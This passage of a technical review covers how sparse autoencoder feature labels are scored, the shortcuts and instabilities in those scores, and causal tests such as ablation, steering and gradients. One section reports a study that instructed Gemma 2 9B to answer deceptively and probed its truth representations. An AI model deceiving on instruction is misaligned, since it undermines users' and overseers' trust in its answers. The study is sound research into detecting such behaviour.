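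The current version of the software still leaks the answer. It always marks the same position in inactive 32-token snippets, but marks that position in only 4.3% of activating ones. Checking only whether that position is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.978. Detection avoids this problem because its snippets have no marks.

Simulation has a related weakness. Its correlation combines two abilities, choosing the right snippets and choosing the right tokens within them:

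r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂.

Here r_w is the correlation between predictions and activations within snippets, and r_b is the correlation between their snippet averages. η² is the share of the variance in activations that lies between snippets, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A prediction that is constant within each snippet can score up to η, even though it doesn't identify which tokens activate the feature.

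Chen calculated this for 400 of the neurons from the 2023 study. On average, η was 0.288 and GPT-4's predictions scored 0.160. Reaching 0.288 requires knowing each snippet's true average. The released files list the five strongest snippets first, and predicting 1 for every token in those five and 0 elsewhere scored 0.227 without using the averages. GPT-4 could not have used this order because it did not see it.

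### Why the rankings may still be right

Chen tested whether the scorers used this shortcut by changing the marks on the inactive snippets to follow the same distribution as those on the activating ones. The counting rule fell to 0.499, but the balanced accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B changed by only −0.001, with an interval from −0.005 to 0.003. Llama apparently did not rely on the marks. It could still have answered some items correctly without the label, for example by detecting that randomly marked words have nothing in common.

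Gemini may have relied on the marks to some extent. It was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an activating snippet when the middle token was unmarked, while for Llama the difference was under four points and could have been zero. Even if snippets with an unmarked middle token are harder to judge, that would not easily explain why only Gemini's acceptance rate fell so much.

Even if scorers do use a shortcut, it can raise scores without changing which label or dictionary scores highest. If it adds 0.1 to every score, the rankings stay the same. It can change a ranking only if it raises the scores of some features more than others, and Chen looked for this in two ways.

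The first test used Jev, a commercial model that chooses among set answers instead of generating text. Jev produced simulation scores for 49 features, both on Neuronpedia's snippets and on ordinary web text cut at random positions. If Neuronpedia's way of cutting snippets determined the ranking, the Neuronpedia scores should have resembled those of a rule that always predicts activity on the middle token. They had a rank correlation of 0.51 with that rule's scores and 0.73 with Jev's scores on ordinary text. However, the test had little power. When Chen added a shortcut to half of 43 features, the test missed it in all 200 trials.

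The second test concerned a published comparison in which a Gemma dictionary with 131,000 features scored 0.03 higher on fuzzing than one with 16,000. The counting rule favoured the smaller dictionary by about the same amount, so a scorer that followed it would have narrowed the gap. When Chen corrected the marks and rescored the items with Llama, the gap changed by only 0.004. The study therefore gives good reason to distrust a fuzzing score of 0.84 on its own, but it doesn't show that any published ranking is wrong.

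### Random models and random directions

Another check is to repeat the labeling and scoring on a model whose learned parameters have been replaced with random ones. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random parameters. They then produced and scored labels for 100 features from each autoencoder. The fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped for the largest model and differed more for the smallest.

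A random network can get high scores because it still processes each word consistently. If "cat" always enters the network as the same list of numbers, an autoencoder can find a feature for "cat", and an explainer can easily label it. Heap and colleagues tested this with a control in which a trained model received fresh random noise in place of each occurrence of a token, and the scores fell to roughly chance.

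The average score didn't reflect a difference between the features of the trained and random models. In the trained models, features at later layers were active on a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts, while those in the random models mostly remained active on only one or a few tokens.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* instead keeps the trained model and tests the partly random autoencoders described earlier. GPT-4o-mini wrote labels for 200 features of each autoencoder, then used them to classify 50 activating and 50 inactive sequences. In one autoencoder design, the labels scored 0.88 on average when feature directions had to stay close to their random starting values, and 0.90 when the autoencoder was fully trained.

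Keeping the directions close to their starting values still allowed quite a lot of learning. They had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with those values, which left up to 36% of each direction's squared length free to change. The encoder, which decides when a feature is active, also trained normally. When the encoder's directions were random and fixed, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. When Paulo and colleagues tested an untrained autoencoder, the median score was 0.55 for fuzzing and 0.54 for detection, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for a trained one. Random labels scored 0.51 on both. So the scores do fall when a feature has no describable pattern, but some describable patterns require very little learning.

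These results don't make any individual label wrong. If a feature in a random network is active on "cat" and nothing else, the label "the word 'cat'" is correct and should get a high score, even though the network has learned nothing about cats. In a trained model, a high score is also evidence about which texts activate the feature, but not evidence that training produced the feature or that the autoencoder found the right way to divide up the model's state. Heap and colleagues claim only that high average scores don't guarantee interesting features, and *Sanity Checks* describes its results as a criticism of evaluation methods, not a rejection of sparse autoencoders.

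The random models do give a reason to be more cautious about abstract labels. If "legal proceedings" and "the word 'court'" both score 0.90 for a feature on the same snippets, the scores give no reason to prefer the more abstract label. Scoring the simplest rival label on the same snippets takes very little extra work and would reveal this.

### The same label on different snippets

Scores also depend on settings that have nothing to do with the label's accuracy. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed one setting at a time for features of Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, another open model. They measured stability with the intraclass correlation (ICC):

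ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features).

An ICC near 1 means each feature's score stays about the same when the setting changes. A value below 0.5 is poor by the usual convention. Each cell gives the result for Pythia, then Apertus.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
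| Random draw of activating snippets | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| Explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| Paraphrase of the label | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

Simulation and detection scores hardly depended on how the label was phrased, but they changed greatly when new snippets were drawn from the same texts. For both measures, the ten best features on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random sets of ten would, which with 250 features is an average of 0.4 features in common.

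This instability is not visible in averages. Pythia's mean detection score stayed between 0.655 and 0.688 across four collections of text, even though the scores of individual features changed a great deal. Autoencoder design mattered less than the settings. For simulation on Pythia, the choice of snippets accounted for 59% of the variance and the design for less than 7%.

Some of the instability could be legitimate, since a feature for programming terms may deserve different scores on computer code and on Wikipedia. Differences in the type of text can't explain the poor agreement between two collections of general web text, or the effect of drawing new snippets from one collection. An intraclass correlation (ICC) can also be low because the features are all about equally well described, which leaves little variance between them. The results cover one layer in each model and one scorer, Gemini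 Flash.

Fuzzing was the least reliable measure here, although Paulo and colleagues found that it agreed best with people. The two groups used different scorers and different items, so both results could be right. EleutherAI, which developed the method, found that an early version using Llama 3 70B did well when the correct tokens were marked but failed badly when the wrong ones were. A score that depends heavily on one kind of item may change a lot with the mix of items.

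### Why people use the scores anyway

The strongest argument for automatic scores is that no other method works at this scale. At Paulo and colleagues' prices, detection scores for all 131,000 features in a dictionary would cost about $770. By the earlier estimate, human judgments of a single label on a whole image dataset would cost nearly as much. Rough scores are enough to decide which labels to examine more closely.

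The scores also agree with human judgment to some extent. Paulo and colleagues had people rate how well 81 labels described a total of 700 snippets. The rank correlation with these ratings was 0.69 for fuzzing scores, 0.60 for simulation scores and 0.59 for detection scores. Because the ratings measured how well a label fit the snippets, this agreement doesn't show that either the ratings or the scores would be lower for a label that leaves out part of the concept.

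In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) used people instead of a language model as scorers. Their sparse autoencoder works on embeddings, lists of numbers that each represent a whole medical question or passage in a search system. Five medical experts read the labels of 30 features and predicted whether each feature would be active on a given passage. Half of the 30 passages activated the feature in question. The experts' average prediction had a correlation of 0.81 with the correct answers and classified 27 of the 30 passages correctly. In all three errors, the feature was active but predicted to be inactive.

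With so few passages, the 95% interval for that accuracy runs from about 74% to 97%. The 30 features came from the 60 with the best automatic scores. The result suggests that people can make good predictions from high-scoring labels, but the study had no group of low-scoring labels for comparison. It also didn't compare the experts with the language model on the same passages. The model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.44 with the activations across a broader sample of features, but that sample included features with worse labels.

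Chen also found direct evidence that some scorers use the label. Two scorers made predictions on the randomly cut web passages for the same 49 features, both with each feature's own label and with a shuffled label (one from a different feature).

| Scorer | Own label | Shuffled label | Features on which the own label did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.331 | 0.013 | 46 of 49 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.194 | 0.019 | 41 of 49 |

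About 0.285 of Jev's 0.331 came from identifying the right tokens within a passage. Two similar models did no better with correct labels than with shuffled ones, so each scorer needs its own check.

A shuffled label is easy to beat because it usually describes something unrelated. If a feature responds only to "2000", the label "year 2000 and 2001" will still outscore "cooking". The control shows that the scorer is using the label, but testing whether the label is too broad requires harder texts, such as ones that contain "2001" but not "2000".

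### What to report beside a score

| Control | How to run it | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Score the same items with labels from other features | The score barely falls |
| Label-free rules | Predict the answers from marks, positions or order alone | A rule does as well as the scorer |
| New draws | Repeat the scoring with freshly sampled snippets | The label's score or rank changes a lot |
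| Harder inactive texts | Use texts that activate features with similar directions | Accuracy falls sharply |
| Random model | Train and score an autoencoder on a randomised copy of the model | The average scores are close |

The first four apply to individual labels. The random model applies to claims about a whole dictionary, because its features don't correspond one to one with the trained model's.

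Chen recommends cutting snippets at random positions, including the beginning-of-sequence token, and drawing the marks on inactive and activating snippets from the same distribution. For simulation, Chen also recommends reporting how much of the correlation comes from within snippets. Van der Ben and colleagues ask researchers to state the text collection, how they sampled the snippets, the number of draws, the explainer and at least one measure of stability. Researchers should also state the scorer's name and version, since van der Ben and colleagues kept the scorer fixed in their experiments.

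An entry for a feature labelled "mathematics" could be as short as this invented example: "Detection, balanced accuracy 0.84 (0.80–0.87 over five draws); shuffled labels 0.52; best label-free rule 0.50; harder inactive texts 0.61." The scores of 0.52 and 0.50 would show that the scorer needed the label to do well. The drop to 0.61 on harder inactive texts would suggest that "mathematics" is too broad, and the next step would be to read the texts that the scorer got wrong.

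## Why activation data do not show what a feature does

Suppose the label "mathematics" passes every test described so far. The feature is active on new maths texts and inactive on near misses, and a scorer predicts its activations well. This is good evidence about when the feature is active, but no evidence that the feature affects what the model writes. A feature's activation depends only on the text and the layers before it. Replacing the weights in all the later layers with random numbers would change neither the feature's activations on the same texts nor the label's scores.

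### Two causal questions

Comparing existing texts does not show whether a property of the text causes a feature to activate, because concepts and surface cues occur together, as maths and equals signs do. It also does not show whether the activation affects the output, because the text influences both the activation and the output. If a feature is active on "3 + 4 =" and the model then writes "7", the feature and the digit will tend to occur together, even if the model works out the sum entirely with other features.

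Changing one part of a text while keeping the rest fixed can show what activates a feature, as inserting cue tokens did for the supposed reasoning features. But the edit changes many features at once, and any of them could have caused the new output, so this method doesn't show what a particular feature does.

| Method | Does the property cause the activation? | Does the activation affect the output? |
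|---|---|---|
| Compare existing texts | unresolved | unresolved |
| Edit the text | answered, if only that property changes | unresolved |
| Keep the text and change the activation | unresolved | answered for the change tested |

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts such questions using computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder. The lowest rung is association (do A and B occur together?), the next is intervention (does changing A change B?), and the highest is the counterfactual (would changing A have changed B in this particular case?). Evidence from one rung doesn't justify a claim on a higher one. The paper places automatic labels on the lowest rung because predicting a feature's activations on held-out text doesn't confirm the feature's causal role.

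The main example is refusal. If a layer's state predicts whether a model will refuse a request, then refusal can be read from that layer, but the state may not cause it. An earlier layer might encode something else that influences both. If changing the state led to more refusals, that would show the change has this effect on the prompts tested, but not that it is the model's only mechanism for refusing.

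### Encoded but not used

A model can encode information without using it. Suppose a toy model's state consists of two numbers, x1 and x2, which are both 1 on maths texts and 0 on all others. A feature whose activation is x1 detects maths texts with 100% sensitivity and no false positives. If the later layers give the token "=" a score of 3 × x2, the feature also predicts this score perfectly. But setting x1 to zero does not change the model's output, because the later layers use only x2.

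Real networks do store information that does not help with their task. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. They then trained a probe on the network's internal state to tell past from present. For one network, the probe was right 78% of the time, compared with 80% when the training data had mixed tenses and 50% for guessing.

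Much of that information came from the pretrained word representations given to the networks. With random starting representations, the probe's accuracy fell to about 63%, again with little difference between the two versions of the data. Ravichander and colleagues also ran a simpler test, in which the task was to judge whether two strings began with the same letter. They inserted the letter "c" at random into half the strings. A probe still detected the "c" considerably better than chance, though less well when the network's state was smaller.

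These networks were much simpler than current language models, but they show that a network can encode a property without using it. Failing to find a property can be more informative, since a network can hardly use information that its state doesn't contain. Neuroscientists have the same problem with brain recordings. *Constraints on the design of neuromorphic circuits* (2022) points out that measuring how much information a group of neurons carries does not show whether the information travels further or influences behaviour.

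Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined the gap in Gemma 2 9B. They instructed the model to answer "True" or "False" deceptively about factual statements, and used an existing probe that detects whether a statement is true. They ranked 16,384 features by how closely each one's direction matched the probe's, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to each feature. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings, though chance alone would give about 0.6. They then ablated different sets of 16 features:

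| Features ablated | Answers that flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Chosen by direction and activation strength | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features closest to the probe's direction changed the probe's reading three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. They still flipped far more answers than random features did, so the model was using some of them. The selection in the third row, which took activation strength into account, had the largest effect on both the probe and the answers. This limits the paper's conclusion, because it shows that probes can help find influential features. Comparing directions alone works poorly, partly because a feature can point in the right direction but almost never be active.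 The experiment covers one model, one layer and one task.

### Why more activation data would not settle it

It might seem that enough data would eventually reveal a feature's effect, especially if researchers recorded the model's outputs along with its states. Guo and colleagues prove that in general it doesn't. Their argument is easiest to follow with a state of two numbers. Suppose every text produces a state in which x2 is 0, so that the observed states differ only in x1. Let F be the function that later layers apply to the state to produce an output. Two candidates for F fit all the data:

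| State (x1, x2) | Output if F = x1 | Output if F = x1 + 5·x2 |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), observed | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 0), observed | 2 | 2 |
| (4, 0), observed | 4 | 4 |
| (2, 1), after an edit | 2 | 7 |

Adding 1 to x2 has no effect under the first function and raises the output by 5 under the second. A million more texts with x2 = 0 would not help to choose between them. An effect of −5 or 1,000 would fit the data just as well, so the data don't determine even its sign.

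The general proof has the same steps:

1. Take the differences between all pairs of observed states. Together they span a set of directions, V, along which the data vary.
2. Choose a direction ζ at right angles to everything in V, and an observed state x₀.
3. Define a new function, F(x) + ζ·(x − x₀). The added term is zero at every observed state, so the new function gives the same outputs as F on all the data.
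4. Any statistic computed from the states and outputs therefore has the same value for both functions. This includes correlations, differences between group averages, rank tests and the coefficients of a probe.
5. The effect of adding an edit u to the state differs between the two functions by u·ζ. Unless u lies entirely within V, some choice of ζ gives every possible effect, positive or negative.

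Label tests are in a weaker position than this, because they use activations and don't record outputs at all.

The proof assumes that adding a straight-line function to a possible F gives another possible F. If a researcher knew in advance a limit on how fast the output could change in any direction, the range of possible effects would be finite but would generally still include more than one value. The result is a specific case of a familiar problem. According to *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026), Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that for almost all causal models, observational data don't determine the effects of interventions.

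Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that shared a task, an answer and a length. No group in their evaluation data had more than 11 prompts, so V, the span of the observed differences, had at most ten dimensions in a space with thousands. For a typical feature, over 99.9% of the length of a steering edit lay outside V.

That figure depends on the small size of the groups as well as on the models. With enough varied texts, the observed states might span the whole space, and this proof would no longer apply. The effect of a small edit could still be unknown, because a curved function can take any value between the observed points. For example, F = x and F = x + sin(2πx) agree at every whole number, but their slopes there are 1 and about 7.3.

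### Three reasons a probe's prediction can be wrong

Researchers often choose features for steering or ablation because their activations correlate with some behaviour. To see how misleading this can be, Guo and colleagues used the correlation to predict the effect of an edit. They fitted a linear regression of the output on the state's component along a feature's direction. A slope of 2 predicts that adding 1 to the state in that direction will raise the output by 2.

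They compared this with the edit's first-order effect, which comes from the gradient. The gradient is the list of slopes of the output with respect to each number in the state, and one backward pass, the calculation also used in training, gives all of them for a prompt. If Δ is the edit, which may differ from prompt to prompt, and ∇F is the gradient, then the first-order effect is

α = average of Δ·∇F over the prompts.

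The gap between the probe's prediction, ρ, and this effect splits exactly into three terms:

ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance.

The Stein residual is the error from using a slope fitted across prompts instead of the average of the slopes at each prompt. The two can differ whenever the output is a curved function of the state.

The omitted-variable term arises when the probe's score correlates with something the edit doesn't change. In the earlier toy model, x1 and x2 always rose together, so the effect of x2 was attributed to a probe on x1. The same happens when an edit changes tokens the probe doesn't cover.

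The edit–gradient covariance matters when the edit is larger on prompts where the output is either more or less sensitive than usual. It is zero when steering adds a fixed amount, because the edit is the same on every prompt. Ablation removes whatever activation is present, so the edit is large on some prompts and zero on others.

Guo and colleagues give a small example of each term. The last column adds the actual average change in the output, which follows from the same functions.

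| Source of the gap | States, equally likely | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | First-order effect | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein residual | −1 or 1 | x³ | add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Omitted variable | x1 and x2 both 0, or both 1 | x2 | add 1 to x1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Edit–gradient covariance | 0 or 2 | x²/4 | set x to 0 | −½ | −1 | −½ |

In the first row, the output rises from −1 to 1 as x goes from −1 to 1, so the fitted slope is 1, but the function's slope is 3 at both points. In the last row, the slope is 0 at x = 0 and 1 at x = 2. Removing 2 at x = 2, where the slope is 1, gives −2. Removing nothing at x = 0 gives 0, so the average is −1.

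The last row also shows that the gradient isn't always the better guide. Setting x to zero lowers the output by ½ on average, exactly as the probe predicts. The gradient is less accurate here because the slope shrinks as x falls, and the first-order effect doesn't account for that. Measurements on real models are therefore needed to tell which prediction works better there.

### Gradients and probes in real models

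Guo and colleagues did this for four pairs of model and dictionary, on eleven tasks such as naming capitals, adding numbers and giving the last letter of a word. They first selected features using FDFI, a statistical measure of importance that uses only activations and outputs. The first-order effect of steering along these features' directions was typically only 3% to 5% of the probe's prediction. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term were both large.

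To test whether random error in the probe's slopes could produce such a gap, the researchers simulated slopes that differed from the first-order effects only by noise. In each of the four models, all 20,000 simulations gave a typical gap smaller than the observed gap.

They then ablated one feature at a time and compared the resulting change in the correct answer's log-probability with both predictions. The prediction errors are measured in standard deviations of that log-probability within a task.

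| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Average error, gradient | Average error, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.026 | 0.329 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.097 | 0.216 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.082 | 0.196 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.009 | 0.308 |

The probe's figures are below the 50% expected by chance, but this doesn't mean that it usually predicted the opposite effect. It used only the prompt's last token, so it predicted no change whenever the feature was inactive there, and the researchers counted that as wrong. A fairer probe would use every token, and when the researchers averaged over the prompt's tokens, the probe almost never missed an edit entirely. It still overstated the first-order effect, though, and disagreed with its sign for 16% to 54% of feature–task pairs, depending on the model and on what they averaged. The table therefore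 exaggerates the difference, but much of the problem remains with every token included.

In one of their examples, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI selected 39 features for this task and ranked feature 102779 first. Ablating it raised the probability only to 0.353. Ablating feature 99439, which ranked 23rd, raised it to 0.403, although the edit was only a quarter as large. The gradient predicted changes of 0.012 and 0.224 standard deviations, close to the actual changes of 0.015 and 0.201.

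Removing feature 99439 made the right answer, "Turkish", more likely, so the feature had been lowering its probability on this prompt. A label based on the texts that activate the feature would not show this.

The Turkish example is an illustration rather than a test. Guo and colleagues chose it after seeing their overall results, using a rule that required the gradient-based selection to beat FDFI's. Ablating feature 99439 had much smaller effects on two similar prompts. It raised the probability of "Arabic" from 0.448 to 0.462 for Lebanon and the probability of "Italian" from 0.622 to 0.629 for Italy.

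In a broader comparison, the researchers used each method to choose sets of up to ten features, then ablated the sets on held-out prompts. Sets chosen with gradients had a larger average effect than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 combinations of model and task. The gradient sets also had a larger average effect than FDFI's sets in 23 of the 28, but the uncertainty was too large to rule out that the two methods perform equally well in general.

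### What gradients and weights add

Anyone who can record a neural network's activations can usually also inspect its weights, the learned numbers that define what each layer computes. In the two-number example, someone who could see the formula would know whether it was x1 or x1 + 5·x2.

The objection is right, and Guo and colleagues agree that gradients supply the missing information. In the example, the slope with respect to x2 is 0 for one function and 5 for the other, even though their outputs are the same on all the data. But gradients are evidence beyond the activation data, so a label checked only against activations gains no support from weights that nobody examined.

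Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, show how much one can learn from weights without running any text through the model. They treat a feature as a pair of directions, one from the encoder and one from the decoder, and compare these with other parts of the model in four ways:

| Direction | Compared with | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder | the model's representations of input tokens | which tokens activate the feature |
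| Decoder | the weights that score possible next tokens | which tokens the feature promotes |
| Decoder | the next layer's query weights | what information an active token looks up in earlier tokens |
| Decoder | the next layer's key weights | how strongly later tokens draw on an active token |

The last two concern attention, the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. Each token has a query and a key, and it takes the most information from the earlier tokens whose keys best match its query. A feature could therefore direct attention in a precise way without making any recognisable group of words more likely.

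For some features, the weights alone suggest a readable label. For example, feature 2250 in a layer 27 dictionary for Gemma 2 9B promotes "trusted", "distrust" and "mistrust". To count such features, Liu and Deng required that a feature's ten most promoted tokens be similar both in spelling and in the model's representation, and that its effect be concentrated on few tokens. About a quarter of the features in two Gemma models met all three conditions. That share depends on cut-offs that Liu and Deng set by inspecting examples, so the variation between layers is more informative than the total.

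In Llama 3.1 8B, almost no features in the early layers promoted a coherent group of tokens, but over half of those in the final layer did. Features that responded to a coherent group of input tokens were more common in the early layers and nearly absent after the first third of the model. A list of promoted tokens is therefore of little use for labelling an early feature in this model.

Predictions based on weights still need checking in the running model, because the layers in between can amplify or cancel a feature's direct effect. Liu and Deng ablated features that promoted coherent tokens and compared each with another feature that was active at the same position and had a direction of about the same length. Ablating the token-promoting feature changed the predicted token's score more in 88% to 100% of pairs, depending on the model and layer. The typical change was 0.8 to 7.1, compared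 with 0.02 to 0.13 for the comparison features. They found even larger relative differences for features that the weights linked to attention queries.

Each test used the prompt that activated the feature most, so the effects on ordinary text would probably be smaller. The four comparisons also cover only some of the routes through which a feature can affect the output. For example, none of them would detect a feature that might act mainly through the next layer's neurons.

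Gradients account for every later route, but only for the prompts tested and only for small changes. In the steering experiments by Guo and colleagues, the first-order effect matched the effect of small edits almost perfectly. When they added five times a feature's maximum activation, the first-order effect was off by more than half its own size for 39% to 74% of feature–task pairs, depending on the model and how they chose the features.

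To predict the effect of an edit, a gradient also has to be multiplied by the size of the edit. Tiwari and colleagues ablated the 16 features with the largest gradients and found that this flipped only 5.4% of answers, less than half the share flipped by ablating the features high in both of their rankings. This is consistent with the good predictions in the other study, which multiplied each gradient by the activation that the ablation removed. Ablating a feature with a gradient of 10 and an activation of 0.01 changes the output by about 0.1, while ablating one with a gradient of 1 and an activation of 5 changes it by about 5.

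## What interventions add to the evidence for a label

Researchers can change a feature's activation while the model is running and see what happens to the output, rather than predict the feature's effect from gradients or weights. The usual methods are ablation, steering and interchange, and each tests a different prediction that follows from the label.

### Three ways to change a feature

Ablation sets the feature's activation to zero, or to its average, and leaves the prompt alone. Steering pushes the activation up, either by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the model's state or by holding the activation at a high value. Interchange copies the activation from a run on one input into a run on another. Suppose a feature labelled "years" really does handle years for the model:

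| Edit | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Ablation | The model gets worse at tasks that depend on a year, but not at others |
| Steering | The model writes about years, or acts as if the prompt contained one |
| Interchange | The model gives the answer that fits the other input's year |

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats ablation as evidence that a feature is necessary over some range of inputs, and steering as evidence that it is sufficient in some context. Interchange, which copies features from one prompt into another, tests the most specific prediction, a particular wrong answer. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prompts, one asking for the country of Paris and the other for the country of Tokyo. If the features copied from the Tokyo prompt represent the country, the model should place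 Paris in Japan, but its answers about the city's language and continent should stay the same.

With sparse autoencoders, measuring the effect of an ablation requires accounting for reconstruction error. The toy state from the start of this report, (3, 0.4), had one active feature and a reconstruction of (2.9, 0.3). Ablating that feature leaves (0.4, 0.3). This differs from the original state by (−2.6, −0.1), of which (−2.5, 0) comes from the feature and (−0.1, −0.1) from reconstruction error. Hoang and colleagues avoid this problem by comparing the ablated reconstruction with the full reconstruction. Adding the reconstruction error back after the edit also solves it.

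### Swapping neurons in GPT-2 XL

In 2023, Huang and colleagues ran an interchange test on GPT-2 XL neurons, using the labels that GPT-4 had written for Bills and colleagues. They chose six common concepts and two tasks for each:

| Concept | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Numbers | convert units; compare two years |
| Verbs | use the right tense; tell transitive from intransitive verbs |
| Locations | name a country's capital; name a landmark's city |
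| Names of people | choose "he" or "she"; name a politician's position |
| Time expressions | match the tense to the time; name the next day |
| Plurals | match the verb to its subject; match the pronoun to its noun |

For each task, they filled a template with at least 30 words or phrases that GPT-2 XL handled correctly, and paired the resulting prompts at random to get 256 pairs. They then copied the activations of a set of neurons from the first prompt in each pair into the second, and counted how often the model switched to the first prompt's answer. For example, copying activations from "The year after 2000 is" into "The year after 2023 is" should produce "2001".

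The researchers chose the neurons at random, by GPT-4's scores for labels naming the concept, or by how well the neurons' activations distinguished the concept's words from other words in the test prompts. They varied the size of the set from 1% to 100% of the neurons.

On most tasks, the neurons chosen by label score did about as well as random ones, while those chosen by activation did far better. The only exception was the labels for numbers, which led to better choices than random but far worse ones than activation did. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons with the best activation match accounted for 80% of the causal effect. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron was enough.

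A neuron can fit a label like "years" perfectly and still fail the test. If it were equally active on every year, copying its activation from "2000" to "2023" would change nothing. This could help explain why single neurons failed, but not why the two ways of choosing neurons gave such different results, because both sets were tested with the same swaps.

The activations therefore contained useful information about which neurons mattered, and most of it was missing from the labels and their scores. The comparison somewhat favored the activation-based choice, which used words from the test prompts themselves. But choosing neurons by label also barely beat choosing them at random, which had no such advantage. Huang and colleagues conclude that someone using these labels to decide which weights to edit would do about as well by choosing at random.

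### Steering tests for dictionary features

These results concern neurons, whose labels were often inaccurate already. Gur-Arieh and colleagues used steering to test labels for dictionary features. They gave the model three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", and amplified the feature at four strengths to get 12 short texts. They did the same for two random features. A language model then received the label and the three sets of texts and had to pick the set that matched, with a one-in-three chance of guessing correctly.

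For features of Gemma 2's running state, the judge chose correctly 49% of the time with labels written from activating texts, 57% with labels written from the tokens that the feature's direction promotes, and 55% with labels written from the tokens that rose most during steering. If the judge guessed whenever a label was no help, the labels helped in about 24%, 35% and 32% of cases, respectively. Labels written from activating texts therefore contain some information about a feature's effect, but less than labels written from promoted tokens.

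On the input test described earlier, the order was reversed, and labels from activating texts did best. Combining the sources improved results for Gemma 2 on both tests by 6% to 10% over the best single source. The steering test may favour labels based on promoted tokens, though, because a feature that makes the model repeat certain words is easy to match to a list of those words.

Promoted tokens can also suggest inputs to try. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features that Neuronpedia listed as never active and wrote up to 1,600 prompts for each, based on the tokens the feature promoted or suppressed. They found at least one activating prompt for 62% of the features from the running state and 9% of those from the layers' neurons. In most of these cases, the prompt was only the beginning-of-sequence token and one other token. Random prompts might also have activated some of the features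 in that many attempts, so a comparison with them would make the result more convincing.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, separate features that detect something in the input from features that have a readable effect on the output. They start with the 20 tokens that a feature's direction promotes most. The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that appear in this list. For the output score, they amplify the feature on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure the change in

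(1 − r/V) × p,

where r is the rank of the best-placed token from the list, p is its probability and V is the size of the vocabulary.

Researchers scored 100 random features per layer in two Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third tended to show the opposite. Few features scored high on both. When the researchers removed the features with output scores below 0.01, about 60% of the total, texts steered with the remaining features contained more of the promoted tokens. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

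The output score already measures whether steering promotes these tokens, so it should predict how often they appear in longer texts. A stronger test is AxBench, a benchmark on which a language model rates steered answers for concept, fluency and relevance to the instruction. These are the combined ratings, out of 2, for Gemma 2 9B:

| Features | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| As the benchmark's creators reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
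| Arad and colleagues, no filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Arad and colleagues, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Filtering features by their effects raised the rating by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31, compared with Arad and colleagues' own unfiltered features. The two- to threefold gain they describe is relative to the figures from the benchmark's creators.

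### Labels from Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, got good steering results from features they chose mainly by activation. Their labels came from people instead of a language model. Users of the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange tag their posts with topics such as "baseball", and the researchers looked for features that were active on posts with a given tag and inactive on the rest.

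They counted a feature as "on" for a post if it was active on more than a threshold share of the post's tokens. They compared these results with the tags using a version of F1 that penalises false positives heavily. For a tag on 1% of posts, each false positive counted about ten times as much as a miss. They ignored tags with fewer than 50 posts, removed features with low output scores, and kept the 50 best matches from each forum.

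In an instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, steering with these features introduced the labelled concept almost as reliably as asking for it in the prompt. When the "China" feature was amplified, the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama, with a guide to Beijing. With the "alcohol" feature amplified, it correctly translated "good evening" into French and then warned against excessive drinking.

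When Jørgensen and Hansen dropped the output-score filter, performance fell only modestly, so most of the features that matched a tag well also had the corresponding effect. The selected features also steered better than random ones when both sets kept their original Neuronpedia labels. Some of the improvement therefore came from the choice of features rather than better wording of the labels.

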